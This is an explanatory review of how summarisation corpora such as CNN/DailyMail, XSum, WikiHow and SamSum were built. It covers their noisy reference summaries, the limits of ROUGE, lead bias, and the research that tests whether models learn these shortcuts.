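# Dataset artifacts in summarisation corpora: how noisy reference summaries reward shortcuts, and whether gains on them carry over to clean data

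## Summaries, scores and dataset artifacts

Automatic summarisation uses computers to produce a short text that carries the main information of a longer one. Extractive systems copy passages from the article, and abstractive systems rephrase it. From about 2015 to 2022, most summarisation research relied on large collections of web pages, above all CNN/DailyMail, XSum and WikiHow, which pair each article with a short text from the same page. Researchers treated these short texts as reference summaries, but many were poor ones. Some stated facts that the article lacked, and others ended in a link to a different story. A program trained on such texts and scored against others like them could gain points by imitating their faults. Part of the progress reported in those years may therefore come from this imitation rather than from better summarising.

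### How a summariser learned

A summarisation corpus pairs each source article with a reference summary, or reference. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a corpus of 226,711 BBC stories. In one example pair, the article reports that an aircraft came down on a beach south-west of Lisbon and that a middle-aged man and a young girl died. The reference is a single sentence about a man and a child, a light aircraft and an emergency landing in Portugal. Narayan and her colleagues randomly split the pairs into 204,045 for training, 11,332 for tuning settings and 11,334 for the final test.

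Early systems learned only from the document-summary pairs in a corpus. By 2020, researchers usually started with a pretrained language model, a neural network that had already learned the regularities of written language from a much larger mass of text, and fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on the pairs of one corpus. *PEGASUS* (2019) is typical. It first trained a network to write out important sentences removed from ordinary documents, then fine-tuned it on twelve corpora and reported the best scores to date on all twelve. A thousand pairs were enough for strong results on some corpora, and on several, human judges rated the output as highly as the references. Fine-tuning was short and fairly standard. For example, *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning* (Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) ran the public version of BART, another pretrained model, through the training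 pairs of each large corpus five times.

During fine-tuning the model receives an article and assigns a probability to each word of the reference in turn. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, describe the aim as maximising p(y|x), the probability of the output text y given the input x. In practice one minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, the log loss. For an article x and a reference with words y₁ to yₙ it is

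L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

A reference word that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so low-probability words dominate. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the total. The loss doesn't measure whether the article supports a word, so the model also learns faults in the references.

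### Counting shared words

After training, the model summarises every test article, and a program compares each summary with the stored reference. The standard measure is ROUGE, a family of scores that count overlapping words and phrases. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Each comes in three forms. Precision (P) is the share of the model's words or pairs that also occur in the reference. Recall (R) is the share of the reference's words or pairs that also occur in the model's summary. F, the figure papers usually report, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R).

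Suppose the reference is "a small plane landed on a beach" and the model writes "a plane crashed on a beach". For ROUGE-1, five of the model's six words match (both occurrences of "a", then "plane", "on" and "beach"), so precision is 5/6. The reference has seven words, so recall is 5/7, and F is 10/13, or 0.77. For ROUGE-2, only "on a" and "a beach" match, which is two of the model's five word pairs and two of the reference's six, so F is 4/11, or 0.36. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100 and report the average over the whole test set.

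A summary that says the plane crashed gets a high ROUGE-1 score against a reference that says it landed, while "an aircraft touched down at the seaside", which is close to the truth, would score zero. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, note that ROUGE relies on exact matches and gives no credit for synonyms. Some of these effects of wording even out over thousands of articles, but others do not, because a single reference records one writer's choice of what matters, and people choose differently. When Kryściński and colleagues had five people per article mark the sentences on which they based a summary, at least three agreed, on average, on only 0.6 of a sentence out of nearly seventeen. Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, examined 600 source-summary pairs from three popular corpora by hand and found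 that faithful summaries often score low because the references lack variety.

Faulty references can bias scores in favour of unsupported content. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that when models write text from data tables, some references contain information that the table lacks, and ROUGE gives credit to outputs with similar unsupported content. The same applies to summaries, where a model that invents details the reference writer also added gets matches that a model keeping to the article would miss.

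### Noise, artifacts and shortcuts

Noise in summarisation corpora means faults in the reference summaries, such as facts absent from the article, irrelevant text and leftover fragments of a web page. Kryściński and colleagues show a CNN/DailyMail reference about the footballer Michael Carrick that ends with a pointer to a separate story about his team's Christmas party. In Newsroom, another news corpus, they found a reference that consists entirely of an invitation to read the *Washington Post*.

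A dataset artifact is a regularity in a corpus that a model can learn but that comes from how people collected the data, not from the task. A clear example comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build the corpora, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of the test items in SNLI, one of the main corpora, and for about 53% in another, MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. The classifier could do this because the workers had habits. They tended to use "nobody" or "never"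 to contradict a premise, and to add a purpose when writing something that was only possible. For example, a woman selling bamboo sticks became a woman selling them to provide for her family.

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test items into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% on the whole test, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The artifacts inflated the models' scores but don't account for all of their success, since 72.7% is still far above chance. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a classifier that can still predict, with over 78% accuracy, which hypotheses will make a hypothesis-only model confident, using little more than single words and negations.

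None of these hypotheses is wrong. Gururangan and colleagues stress that an artifact makes no single example incorrect and that the problem is the skewed distribution. A dataset can therefore have artifacts without noise. News stories that put the essentials first are good news stories, but a model trained on them may learn to copy the opening. Noise creates an artifact only when its faults follow a pattern, with the same kind of fault recurring in the same kind of place, such as a link that always begins with "READ:".

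Models readily learn noise that follows a pattern. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) compared random and patterned noise by mislabelling half of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they drew each wrong label at random, the classifier still reached 85.35% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, down from 95.30%. When they gave all the mislabelled images in a class the same wrong label, accuracy fell to 40.72%. They argue that random errors push the model's parameters in all directions and largely cancel, while consistent errors push them in the same direction.

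The contrast between consistent and random errors depends on how many labels are wrong. With a third of the labels wrong, Peng and Jin's classifier did nearly as well under consistent errors (87.99%) as under random ones (89.19%). It collapsed under consistent errors when half the labels were wrong, at which point the false label was as common as the true one. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) had found the same threshold with handwritten digits. Even with twenty noisy labels for every clean one, and with errors biased towards particular classes, the network held up as long as the correct label remained the most likely by a small margin. A rare pattern therefore need not dominate a classifier's answers. The threshold for a summary is probably lower, because a summary has many words and an unsupported name can appear wherever the article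 does not determine the next one.

Random errors cancel out in running text too. Peng and Jin trained the language model GPT-2 while replacing half of the words it had to predict with random ones, and its log loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. The rise of 0.72 is close to the natural logarithm of two, as expected if the model had learned to assign half of its probability to random words. Because that half is spread over a vocabulary of some 50,000 entries, no particular wrong word becomes likely, whereas if it were concentrated on one phrase, that phrase would be as likely as the correct text.

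They also tested systematic faults in summaries, using a model trained from scratch on CNN/DailyMail. Replacing half of the references with the output of a barely trained summariser raised the log loss by 17.9%, compared with 31.5% in a matching translation experiment. They attribute the smaller rise to the long article, which constrains what the summary can contain. But their "clean" baseline was CNN/DailyMail as scraped, including any faults it already had, and one cannot tell from an average loss whether particular faults reappear in the summaries.

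A shortcut is a way to score well by using an artifact instead of doing the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under changed conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to guessing when position no longer indicated the answer, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Similarly, a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays did surprisingly badly at new hospitals because it had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and to rely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

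A random split hides such rules because it is designed to make the test part resemble the training part, and so it reproduces the habits of the people and programs that made the corpus. Geirhos and colleagues observe that one cannot distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut on such a test, since both give the right answers. XSum has a random split, and its stories run from 2010 to 2017, so two reports of one event can end up in different parts. CNN/DailyMail is a partial exception. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), who first gathered its articles for question answering in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, divided them by date and reserved April 2015 for the test. That separates the events better, but both parts still come from the same two websites, with the same layout and editorial habits. Hermann and colleagues note that the *Daily Mail* reports cures for cancer so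 often that a program that merely counts word sequences can complete its headline "Could Saccharin help beat X?" without the article. They replaced names with arbitrary markers to prevent this, but that does not suit summaries, which need their names.

Clean data are article-summary pairs whose references people wrote or checked to be faithful and relevant. Cleanness is a matter of degree, and SamSum, a small corpus of chat dialogues with references written for the purpose, is cleaner in this sense than XSum. A corpus can also be clean in one respect and poor in another. For example, its references might all be faithful but draw only on the first paragraph of each article.

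### Two questions of transfer

Suppose that model B beats model A by three points of ROUGE-2 on the XSum test set. To find out whether B writes better summaries, one can keep both models unchanged and change the test, using careful new references for the same articles, articles from a later year or another publisher, or human readers in place of ROUGE. If B's lead disappears, it came from something peculiar to XSum. Choubey and colleagues ran a test of this type on 100 recent CNN articles that had no references. Three of the researchers marked the most relevant information in each article, then counted how much of it each model's summary contained and how many unsupported facts the summary included.

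The other question concerns noise correction, meaning any training method that filters, reweights or rewrites faulty references. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) is an example: it combines several automatic fact-checkers to discard misleading references, and reports that models fine-tuned on the remainder improved in factuality and in other respects. Will such a method still help someone whose corpus has few faults to begin with? No change of test can settle this. One has to train again, with and without the correction, on a noisier corpus and on a cleaner one, and compare the two gains:

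gain on the noisy corpus = score(corrected, noisy) − score(ordinary, noisy),

gain on the clean corpus = score(corrected, clean) − score(ordinary, clean).

Whether a gain is real and whether it carries over to clean data are separate questions. For example, human readers might judge that ordinary training on a noisy corpus yields summaries of new articles free of unsupported content 60% of the time, and corrected training 75%. That gain is real and holds however the summaries are tested. On a clean corpus, both methods might reach 85%, because the damage that the correction repairs is absent there. Choubey and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which limits repeated phrases in the training references, may have a similar limitation. It worked best on XSum, the noisiest of their corpora, and they warn that it may mean little for a corpus without learnable artifacts. A method might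 also raise ROUGE on both noisy and clean corpora, for instance by matching the usual length of the references, while readers notice no improvement.

The choice of test also affects the second experiment. If the scores above come from ROUGE against noisy references, they understate the benefit of correction, because a corrected model loses the matches that faulty words would have produced. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, removing the correction for hypothesis-only clues lowered accuracy by only 0.20 percentage points on SNLI, whose test items come from the same crowd-working procedure as its training items. The difference on other data could be large, or there could be none. Filtering also shrinks the training set, so a fair comparison needs both the full corpus and a random sample the same size as the filtered one.

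## 2015 to 2018: how CNN/DailyMail, XSum and WikiHow were built

In the early 2000s people wrote reference summaries specially for research. The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarisation competitions, supplied news stories with several human summaries each, limited to 75 bytes, or about a dozen words. These collections were good enough for scoring systems but far too small for training neural networks. In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) report 624 pairs in the 2003 set and 500 in the 2004 set. Their own network represented each of the 150,000 article words in its vocabulary by 100 numbers learned from the corpus, which comes to 15 million numbers for the word representations alone.

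Gigaword, an archive of nearly ten million newswire documents, contains no summaries, so researchers used headlines as an early substitute and trained systems to produce each headline from the first sentence of its story. *Newsroom* (2018), the paper that introduced the news corpus of that name, calls these headlines "simulated summaries". The method yielded about 3.8 million training pairs, some of them very odd. Tejaswin and colleagues found a report of a rugby match between the United States and Uruguay whose reference reads "London testing, please ignore." Gigaword headlines average eight words, so researchers who wanted longer summaries needed web pages on which a publisher had already paired a short text with a long one.

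### CNN/DailyMail: the highlights beside the story

Hermann and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, built CNN/DailyMail to teach programs to answer questions about a text. Existing question sets held only hundreds of examples. Both news sites published bullet points with their articles, and a program could turn a bullet point into a question by hiding a name in it. For example, a bullet point about a BBC producer allegedly struck by the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson became "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson", with the answer Oisin Tymon. They collected about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 *Daily Mail* articles and made roughly a million questions from them. They discarded articles of more than 2,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and questions whose answer did not appear in the article.

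A year later Nallapati and colleagues, most of them at IBM, changed the script to keep every bullet point of a story in the original order and treat each one as a sentence. This gave 286,817 pairs for training, 13,368 for tuning and 11,487 for testing. Training articles average 766 words, and their reference summaries average 53 words, or between three and four sentences. They ran their experiments on a version that replaced names with markers. The corpus's page on the dataset-sharing platform Hugging Face, *Dataset Card for CNN Dailymail Dataset*, credits Abigail See, Peter Liu and Christopher Manning with the code for the version that keeps the names. Their script adds a full stop to any line without one, because many bullet points have none.

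Converting the corpus from question answering to summarisation removed a safeguard. Hermann and colleagues had dropped questions whose answers were missing from the article, which also filtered out names the article didn't support. Nallapati and colleagues restored all the bullet points, including any that contained such names.

The rule also doesn't account for where the bullet points appeared on the page. Reiter (2022), in *Summarisation datasets should contain summaries!*, traces a CNN story about the actor Daniel Radcliffe back to its web page, where the "story highlights" appear at the top right. Visitors see them alongside the headline and opening paragraph, so an editor can leave out whatever the headline already makes plain. As a result, some of the highlights that a program extracts from the page will not mention the main event.

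The example pair on the Hugging Face page has this fault. The article opens with the death of an American woman on a cruise ship that docked at Rio de Janeiro, the same ship on which 86 passengers had earlier fallen ill. The reference has one sentence about the elderly woman's diabetes and hypertension and one about the 86 passengers. The article supports both sentences, but neither mentions that she died.

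"An American woman died aboard a cruise ship in Rio de Janeiro" has a ROUGE-1 F of 0.11, because only two of its 12 words, "woman" and "ship", occur among the reference's 23. "The woman suffered from diabetes and hypertension" scores 0.47.

Reiter concludes that highlights are not summaries, because their main role is to encourage people to read the article, but this seems too strong for many pairs. Nallapati and colleagues reproduce a story about a director's departure from a superhero film, whose three highlights give the departure, the reason and the planned release date. Few readers would expect more from a summary that short. However, the corpus mixes such pairs with ones like the cruise ship story, and nothing in the files distinguishes them.

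Highlights can also contain labels that made sense only on a live page. A user's copy of the corpus on Hugging Face, *cnn dailymail*, includes a report on a bridge collapse in Minneapolis. The report's reference summary begins with "NEW:", presumably to show returning visitors which bullet point an editor had just added, and the collapse appears only in the last sentence.

### XSum: the opening sentence, cut from the article

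Narayan and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, wanted a corpus on which a system could not do well by copying sentences. Each summary would answer the question "What is the article about?" in one sentence. BBC news pages suited this because they open with an introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author, which the page's HTML labels "story-body_introduction". A program could find that label, store the sentence as the reference and keep everything after it as the article. The articles average 431 words and the references 23.

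A news writer introduces people and events in the opening sentence, and can then refer to "the man", "the crash" or a bare surname. Deleting that sentence from the article therefore deletes the first mention, and often the only full one. The reference summary was accurate on the original page, but the stored article no longer supports it.

Users of the corpus collected examples in a Hugging Face discussion thread, *Summaries contain information not contained in the original doc*. In one pair, the article begins with the time and place of "the crash", at a road junction in Leigh-on-Sea, Essex. A man in his twenties had a head injury and suspected fractures, an air ambulance took him to hospital, and the road was closed for about six hours. The reference is about a jogger who suffered "serious life-changing injuries" when an unmarked police car hit him on its way to an emergency call. The article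 doesn't mention a jogger, a police car or an emergency call, or contain the quotation. Its only hint of police involvement is a closing remark that the IPCC, then the police complaints body for England and Wales, had taken over the investigation. A careful summariser with only the article might write "A man in his 20s was airlifted to hospital after a crash in Leigh-on-Sea", which shares only the words "a" and "to" with the reference.

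Some gaps are smaller. Another article in the thread reports a rugby player's move from "the north London side" to "the Exiles", and his new director of rugby calls him Ben. The reference gives his name as Ben Ransom and the clubs as Saracens and London Irish. Someone who follows rugby could supply both clubs, but the surname can't be inferred from the article. A third reference correctly places a flooded station in south-west London, a detail that anyone who knows New Malden could add. So some of the missing details are general knowledge, while others appeared only in the deleted sentence.

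Commentators disagree about whether the BBC sentence is a summary. Reiter regards it as a lead, which is part of the article and exists partly to catch the reader's interest. In his example, the lead blames Storm Frank for floods in southern Scotland, and the rest of the article never names the storm. *XL-Sum* (2021), which applied a similar method to BBC articles in 44 languages, describes the bold opening paragraph as a professional summary of the main story, unlike the headline, which is there to attract readers. The dispute matters less for the corpus than it may seem, because even a perfect summary of the whole page becomes a faulty reference if removing it from the article also removes facts stated nowhere else.

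This complicates XSum's appeal as a more abstractive corpus. Narayan and colleagues judged it more abstractive because more of the n-grams in its references do not occur in the article. About 36% of single words in XSum references are new, against 17% in both the CNN and the *Daily Mail* parts of the older corpus, and 83% of word pairs are new, against about 54%. In a reference of 23 words, 36% is about eight words. Some of these will be rephrasing, but "jogger" and "Storm Frank" count as new words too. The count does not separate rewording from added information, so a high figure could mean either a demanding corpus or a noisy one. Tejaswin and colleagues read a sample by hand and found plenty of demanding examples and plenty of noisy ones.

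The stored articles also contain leftover page text. Several in the Hugging Face thread still include text such as a notice that the device cannot play media, or the date and time of the last update. *XL-Sum* reports that the first line of many BBC pages held the author's name or a date, so it uses the bold paragraph instead. Such text probably does less harm in the article than in the reference, since a model can learn to skip text that never affects the summary.

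### WikiHow: bold lines without their paragraphs

Koupaee and Wang (2018) wanted a corpus without the news convention of putting the essentials first, so they built *WikiHow* from wikiHow, a website where ordinary people write instructions for everyday tasks. Each page has a title beginning with "How to" and one or more methods, which are divided into steps. Each step starts with a bold line that summarises it, followed by a fuller explanation.

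Koupaee and Wang's program downloaded 142,783 pages and treated every method as a separate article. It joined the bold lines of each method to make the reference and the remaining text to make the article, which gave 230,843 pairs, with articles averaging 580 words and references 62. Some pages had bold lines but no explanations, so Koupaee and Wang discarded every pair whose reference was longer than its article, which left 204,004 pairs. They also released a second version of *WikiHow* on GitHub, in which each step is a separate pair.

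The page "How to Help Save Rivers" shows how the rule works. The bold lines in its first method, on using less water, tell the reader to take quicker showers to conserve water and to turn off the water when not using it. Joined together, they open the reference. The article is the text beneath them, which says to cut showers to ten minutes, then seven, then five, not to let the water run while shaving, and to keep hoses and taps off. This part of the pair is sound, because the paragraphs repeat the advice in other words. In the second method, the text matches the bold line less closely. The first bold line recommends biodegradable cleaning products, while the paragraph below it warns that household chemicals end up in the water supply and suggests natural soaps, vinegar or lemon juice. The paragraph doesn't use the word "biodegradable", because the author had just used it in the bold line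 and had no reason to repeat it.

In WikiHow, the bold line gives an action and its paragraph supplies reasons, quantities and warnings. Without the line, a reader of the paragraph may have to guess the action. The loss is usually less serious than in XSum, since instructions rarely depend on a person's name and a sensible reader can often reconstruct the step.

The length filter removes only the worst cases because it compares the whole reference with the whole article. A step with no explanation can survive if other steps in the same pair have long ones, and the article then contains nothing to support that sentence of the reference. The dataset catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow applies a stricter version, which requires the reference to be less than three-quarters as long as the article, and also cleans up stray commas. Hugging Face's *WikiHow* page lists 157,252 training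 pairs, 5,599 for validation and 5,577 for testing, 168,428 in all. Papers that report results on "WikiHow" may therefore have used noticeably different collections.

The references also lack the page title, which the program stores in a separate field and leaves out of both the article and the reference. A person summarising the river page would presumably mention rivers, but the reference for the first method opens with two commands about showers and taps. A good WikiHow reference is an outline, so a model trained on this corpus learns to write lists of commands. That suits some uses, but the style is specific to the website, and the model will carry it over to other kinds of text.

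Koupaee and Wang, like Narayan and colleagues, measured how abstractive their corpus was by counting n-grams in the reference summaries that were missing from the articles. They found that references and articles shared almost no runs of four or more words, and concluded that systems would have to be more creative. This count also does not distinguish paraphrases from unsupported words.

### SamSum: summaries written for the purpose

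In *SAMSum Corpus*, Gliwa, Mochol and colleagues (2019) at Samsung's research institute in Poland wanted summaries of chat messages, but found that existing collections of text messages, film dialogue and meeting transcripts did not resemble messenger chats. They had linguists make up conversations like their own everyday chats, then asked language experts to write rather short summaries that extracted the important information, included the speakers' names and used the third person. The corpus has 16,369 conversations of 3 to 30 messages, each with a single reference summary.

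The instruction about names shows how much this method differs from cutting up a web page. In a SamSum chat, the speaker's name appears before every message, so any speaker's name used in the reference can be found in the chat. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reprints a typical pair, in which Zara tells Stanley that she went to the swimming pool and lost the earring he gave her for her birthday. The reference states exactly that in one sentence, and the chat supports every part of it.

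Summaries written specifically for a dataset can also contain errors. In an example printed by Gliwa and colleagues, Blair and Chuck arrange to meet their wedding planner at a restaurant, and Chuck asks whether he can order the seafood tagliatelle, which he has been dreaming about since their last visit. The reference also states as fact that the tagliatelle there are very good, when Chuck has only expressed his enthusiasm for them. The quality checks did not test the summaries for faithfulness. Two linguists examined 50 conversations and agreed that 94% looked like real chats that someone could sensibly summarise, compared with 28% in the existing collections, and a later pass corrected formatting and misspelt names.

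Cleaner references did not make ROUGE a better guide to summary quality either. Linguists rated model summaries from −1 (poor) to 1 (good). The dialogue summaries averaged −0.50 and the CNN/DailyMail summaries 0.18, even though the dialogue summaries had the higher ROUGE-1 (43.5 against 39.8).

SamSum has 14,732 training pairs, about a twentieth as many as CNN/DailyMail, and experiments by Gliwa and colleagues give some idea of how the smaller size affected results. A Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, scored 37.3 in ROUGE-1 when trained on SamSum's dialogues alone and 42.4 when they added the CNN/DailyMail pairs, even though news stories look nothing like chats. LightConv, another network, rose from 33.2 to 41.8 on the dialogues alone when it started from word representations from the pretrained model GPT-2. But a third design, which can copy words directly from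 the source, fell from 40.1 to 37.3 when they added the news. Most networks trained from scratch did need hundreds of thousands of pairs, though not all, and that need shrank once pretrained models became available.

A large corpus of professional summaries already existed, so size alone does not explain the choice of corpora. Library scientists had written abstracts for *New York Times* articles, which gave 589,284 training pairs by Narayan and colleagues' count. *Newsroom* remarks that few researchers had used this corpus for summarisation and that its summaries lean towards extraction, and Koupaee and Wang passed over it for the same reason. Researchers wanted references that did not copy the article. The easiest way to find them was to look for corpora whose references had many words absent from the articles, but references that contain facts missing from the article also have many such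 words.

Convenience mattered as well. Reiter points to PriMock57, a set of mock medical consultations with summaries, which his student Francesco Moramarco and colleagues created with actors as patients. The summaries meet a real clinical need, but very few people use the set because it is small, full of medical language and needs clinicians to judge the output. Reiter wonders, in a suggestion he calls "somewhat cynical", whether researchers prefer corpora that make for easy leaderboards. In 2020, Bommasani and Cardie observed in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Summarization Datasets* that almost all popular summarisation corpora came from natural sources with no guarantee of quality, and that for many recent ones hardly anyone had questioned it.

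## 2017 to 2020: high scores from copying the opening sentences

The first shortcut that researchers documented in these corpora exploits the news convention of putting the main facts first, known as the inverted pyramid, and does not depend on faulty references. Summarisation research used this convention long before neural networks. Jung, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Earlier Isn't Always Better*, trace the idea to Edmundson, who proposed in 1969 that important sentences occupy preferred places in a document. The Lead-3 baseline applies the convention by outputting the first three sentences of the article, and it needs no training.

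### Lead-3 against trained models

In *Get To The Point*, See, Liu and Manning (2017) trained an abstractive network on CNN/DailyMail that could either write a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. They also penalised it for returning to passages it had already covered. The copying mechanism raised ROUGE-1 from 31.33 to 36.44, and the penalty raised it to 39.53, well above the best earlier abstractive system. But lead-3, which copies the article's first three sentences, scored 40.34. Lead-3 also scored higher on ROUGE-2 and on METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases, so exact word matching was not the only reason for its advantage.

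The trained network copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, while the reference summaries did so 1.3% of the time. The average article has 781 tokens, but See and colleagues found that cutting articles to their first 400 tokens gave significantly higher scores than allowing up to 800.

They explain the high scores partly by the layout of news and partly by ROUGE, which rewards safe choices. An article has 39 sentences on average and a reference only three or four, so a system can rarely guess which details the editor chose or how the editor phrased them, and copying the opening sentences is the safest choice.

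Two years later, Kryściński and colleagues collected the CNN/DailyMail outputs of 13 neural systems. Against the ordinary references, the systems had ROUGE-1 scores between 39.5 and 41.6, and Lead-3 scored 40.24. When they replaced each reference with the first three sentences of the article, the same outputs scored between 52 and 79.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since any two summaries of one article share its names and vocabulary. ROUGE-4, which measures shared four-word sequences, is a stricter test. The systems scored between 5.7 and 7.5 against the references and between 30 and 73 against the opening sentences. Even the system that borrowed least from the opening scored about four times as high against it as against the references.

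### When the opening is good evidence

Summarisation systems are partly justified in preferring the opening of a news article, because a sentence's position is a clue to its importance. Kryściński and colleagues asked people to read 100 articles and mark the most important sentences. Nearly 60% of the selections fell in the first third of the article, about 25% in the second and 15% in the last.

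However, the first third of a 39-sentence article is 13 sentences, and Lead-3 takes only three. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (Grenander, Dong and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the quality of Lead-3 summaries varies between articles. For a report of a cricket match between Bangladesh and Pakistan, the first three sentences are almost identical to the reference. Another story opens with general questions about standing up for one's beliefs, and only the reference, not the first three sentences, says the story is about an Indiana pizzeria that closed after an online threat.

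Grenander and colleagues also compared how often trained systems and an oracle choose the opening sentences. The oracle is a program that uses the reference summary to pick the three sentences that overlap with it most. Only 27% of the oracle's choices were among the first three sentences, compared with 58% to 70% for the trained systems they examined.

This comparison does not settle whether the systems are taking a shortcut, because the oracle selects sentences using the reference summary. Suppose the first sentence belongs to the ideal selection in 40% of articles and no other position does in more than 15%. A system that can't tell these articles apart does best by choosing the first sentence every time. Heavy use of the opening could therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty. It is a shortcut only if the article contains evidence about importance that the system could have learned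 to use but didn't, and testing this requires altering the articles.

### Where selection models get their signal

Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, trained networks to select sentences on three news corpora and on personal stories, meeting transcripts and medical papers. They then blanked out one class of words at a time: nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, or function words. On CNN/DailyMail, this lowered a network's ROUGE-2 recall of 25.4 by only 0.1 or 0.2. On the meetings, blanking out nouns lowered the score from 5.5 to 3.8.

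Next they shuffled the sentences of every training article and tested on articles in their normal order. On CNN/DailyMail, recall fell from 25.6 to 21.7, below the 24.4 for the opening alone. On the *New York Times* it fell by ten points. Results on the personal stories and meetings hardly changed. None of these networks had position as an explicit input, so they must have learned it from the order of the sentences or from the way opening sentences are written. Two networks of different design chose 87.8% of the same sentences on CNN/DailyMail, which suggests the design mattered little.

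Shuffling sentences also makes a story less coherent, and Grenander and colleagues wanted to separate that effect from the loss of information about sentence position. They trained a selection network, BanditSum, separately on several altered versions of CNN/DailyMail and tested each trained model on all the versions. They averaged ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, the last of which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

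The first three sentences of a shuffled article are in effect three random sentences, and they scored 22.8. On normal articles, a network trained on shuffled ones scored 30.9, Lead-3 scored 32.7 and the ordinary network scored 33.9. Choosing sentences by content alone therefore gained about eight points over random choice, and choosing by position alone gained about ten. The ordinary network could use both but gained only eleven.

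The scores on shuffled test articles are the better evidence of a shortcut. On these, the ordinary network scored 26.2 and the one trained on shuffled articles scored 29.7. Both were tested on the same shuffled text, so incoherence cannot explain the gap. Both had also trained on the same sentences and references, but the ordinary network learned less about which content matters, presumably because it could rely mostly on sentence position. When Grenander and colleagues trained a network on reversed articles, it scored 33.6 on reversed articles and 21.4 on normal ones, which is worse than choosing sentences at random.

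### Attempts to train the habit away

One remedy was to train on shuffled articles first and then on normal ones. It made almost no difference to BanditSum, which scored 41.68 in ROUGE-1 with or without it.

The other remedy that Grenander and colleagues tried was an extra penalty during training. For each sentence sᵢ they computed r(sᵢ), its average ROUGE against the reference, and divided by the total for the article to get a target share:

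P(i) = r(sᵢ) / [r(s₁) + … + r(sₙ)].

The penalty grows as the network's distribution of scores over the sentences moves away from P. This counteracts the network's tendency to end training with scores of almost exactly 1 or 0, with most of the 1s on the opening sentences. The share of selections from the first three sentences fell from 69.9% to 65.1%, and average ROUGE rose by 0.15, a statistically significant but very small gain. On the 100 test articles whose best sentences came latest, many of them about British football, the score rose from 21.6 to 22.0, compared with 42.2 for the oracle.

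Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021), in *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, used one network to select sentences and another to predict, from the selector's internal representation of a sentence, which tenth of the article it came from. They trained the selector to choose well while keeping the predictor's accuracy at chance. They had to use several predictors, because with only one the selector still stored position in a different form.

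The method lowered average ROUGE by 0.09 points on CNN/DailyMail and raised it by 0.29 on XSum, a corpus the selector had not trained on. On CNN/DailyMail, the full selector scored 41.02 in ROUGE-1. A version that received only the positions of the sentences scored 40.13, and a version that received only their words scored 37.82.

Such methods could not gain much on CNN/DailyMail, because the test articles have the same layout as the training articles and a system loses little by relying on it. Some researchers exploited the layout instead. *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019) describes training a model to write the first three sentences of a news article from the rest, which requires no reference summaries. These opening sentences are a reasonable source of training data, but they carry the same risk as XSum's summaries of including content that the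 rest of the article doesn't support.

The tendency has weakened in recent language models, at least on other tasks. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to trillions of parameters on multiple-choice and multi-document tasks in five languages. Larger models were less sensitive to position, and models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. Results for summarisation are more mixed. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured the opening only mildly, while other models favoured it strongly, especially when writing very short summaries.

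### Training on one corpus and testing on another

If a system scores well because of the layout of one corpus, its score should fall on a corpus with a different layout. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Data Bias in Neural Extractive Summarization Models*, trained a network that selects sentences on each of five corpora and tested it on all five. The network trained on CNN/DailyMail reached a ROUGE-2 of 21.7 on *New York Times* articles, against 25.4 when trained on that newspaper. On arXiv research papers it scored 9.6, against 16.9 when trained on such papers and 9.3 for taking the opening sentences. On medical papers its score was within 0.2 of that for the opening sentences.

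These networks only copy sentences, so the losses come from choosing the wrong ones, not from a different style of writing. It is harder to tell whether they chose badly because they had learned to favour certain positions or because the subject differed from their training data, since Zhong and colleagues found that corpora differed in both the position of the key sentences and the phrases they contained.

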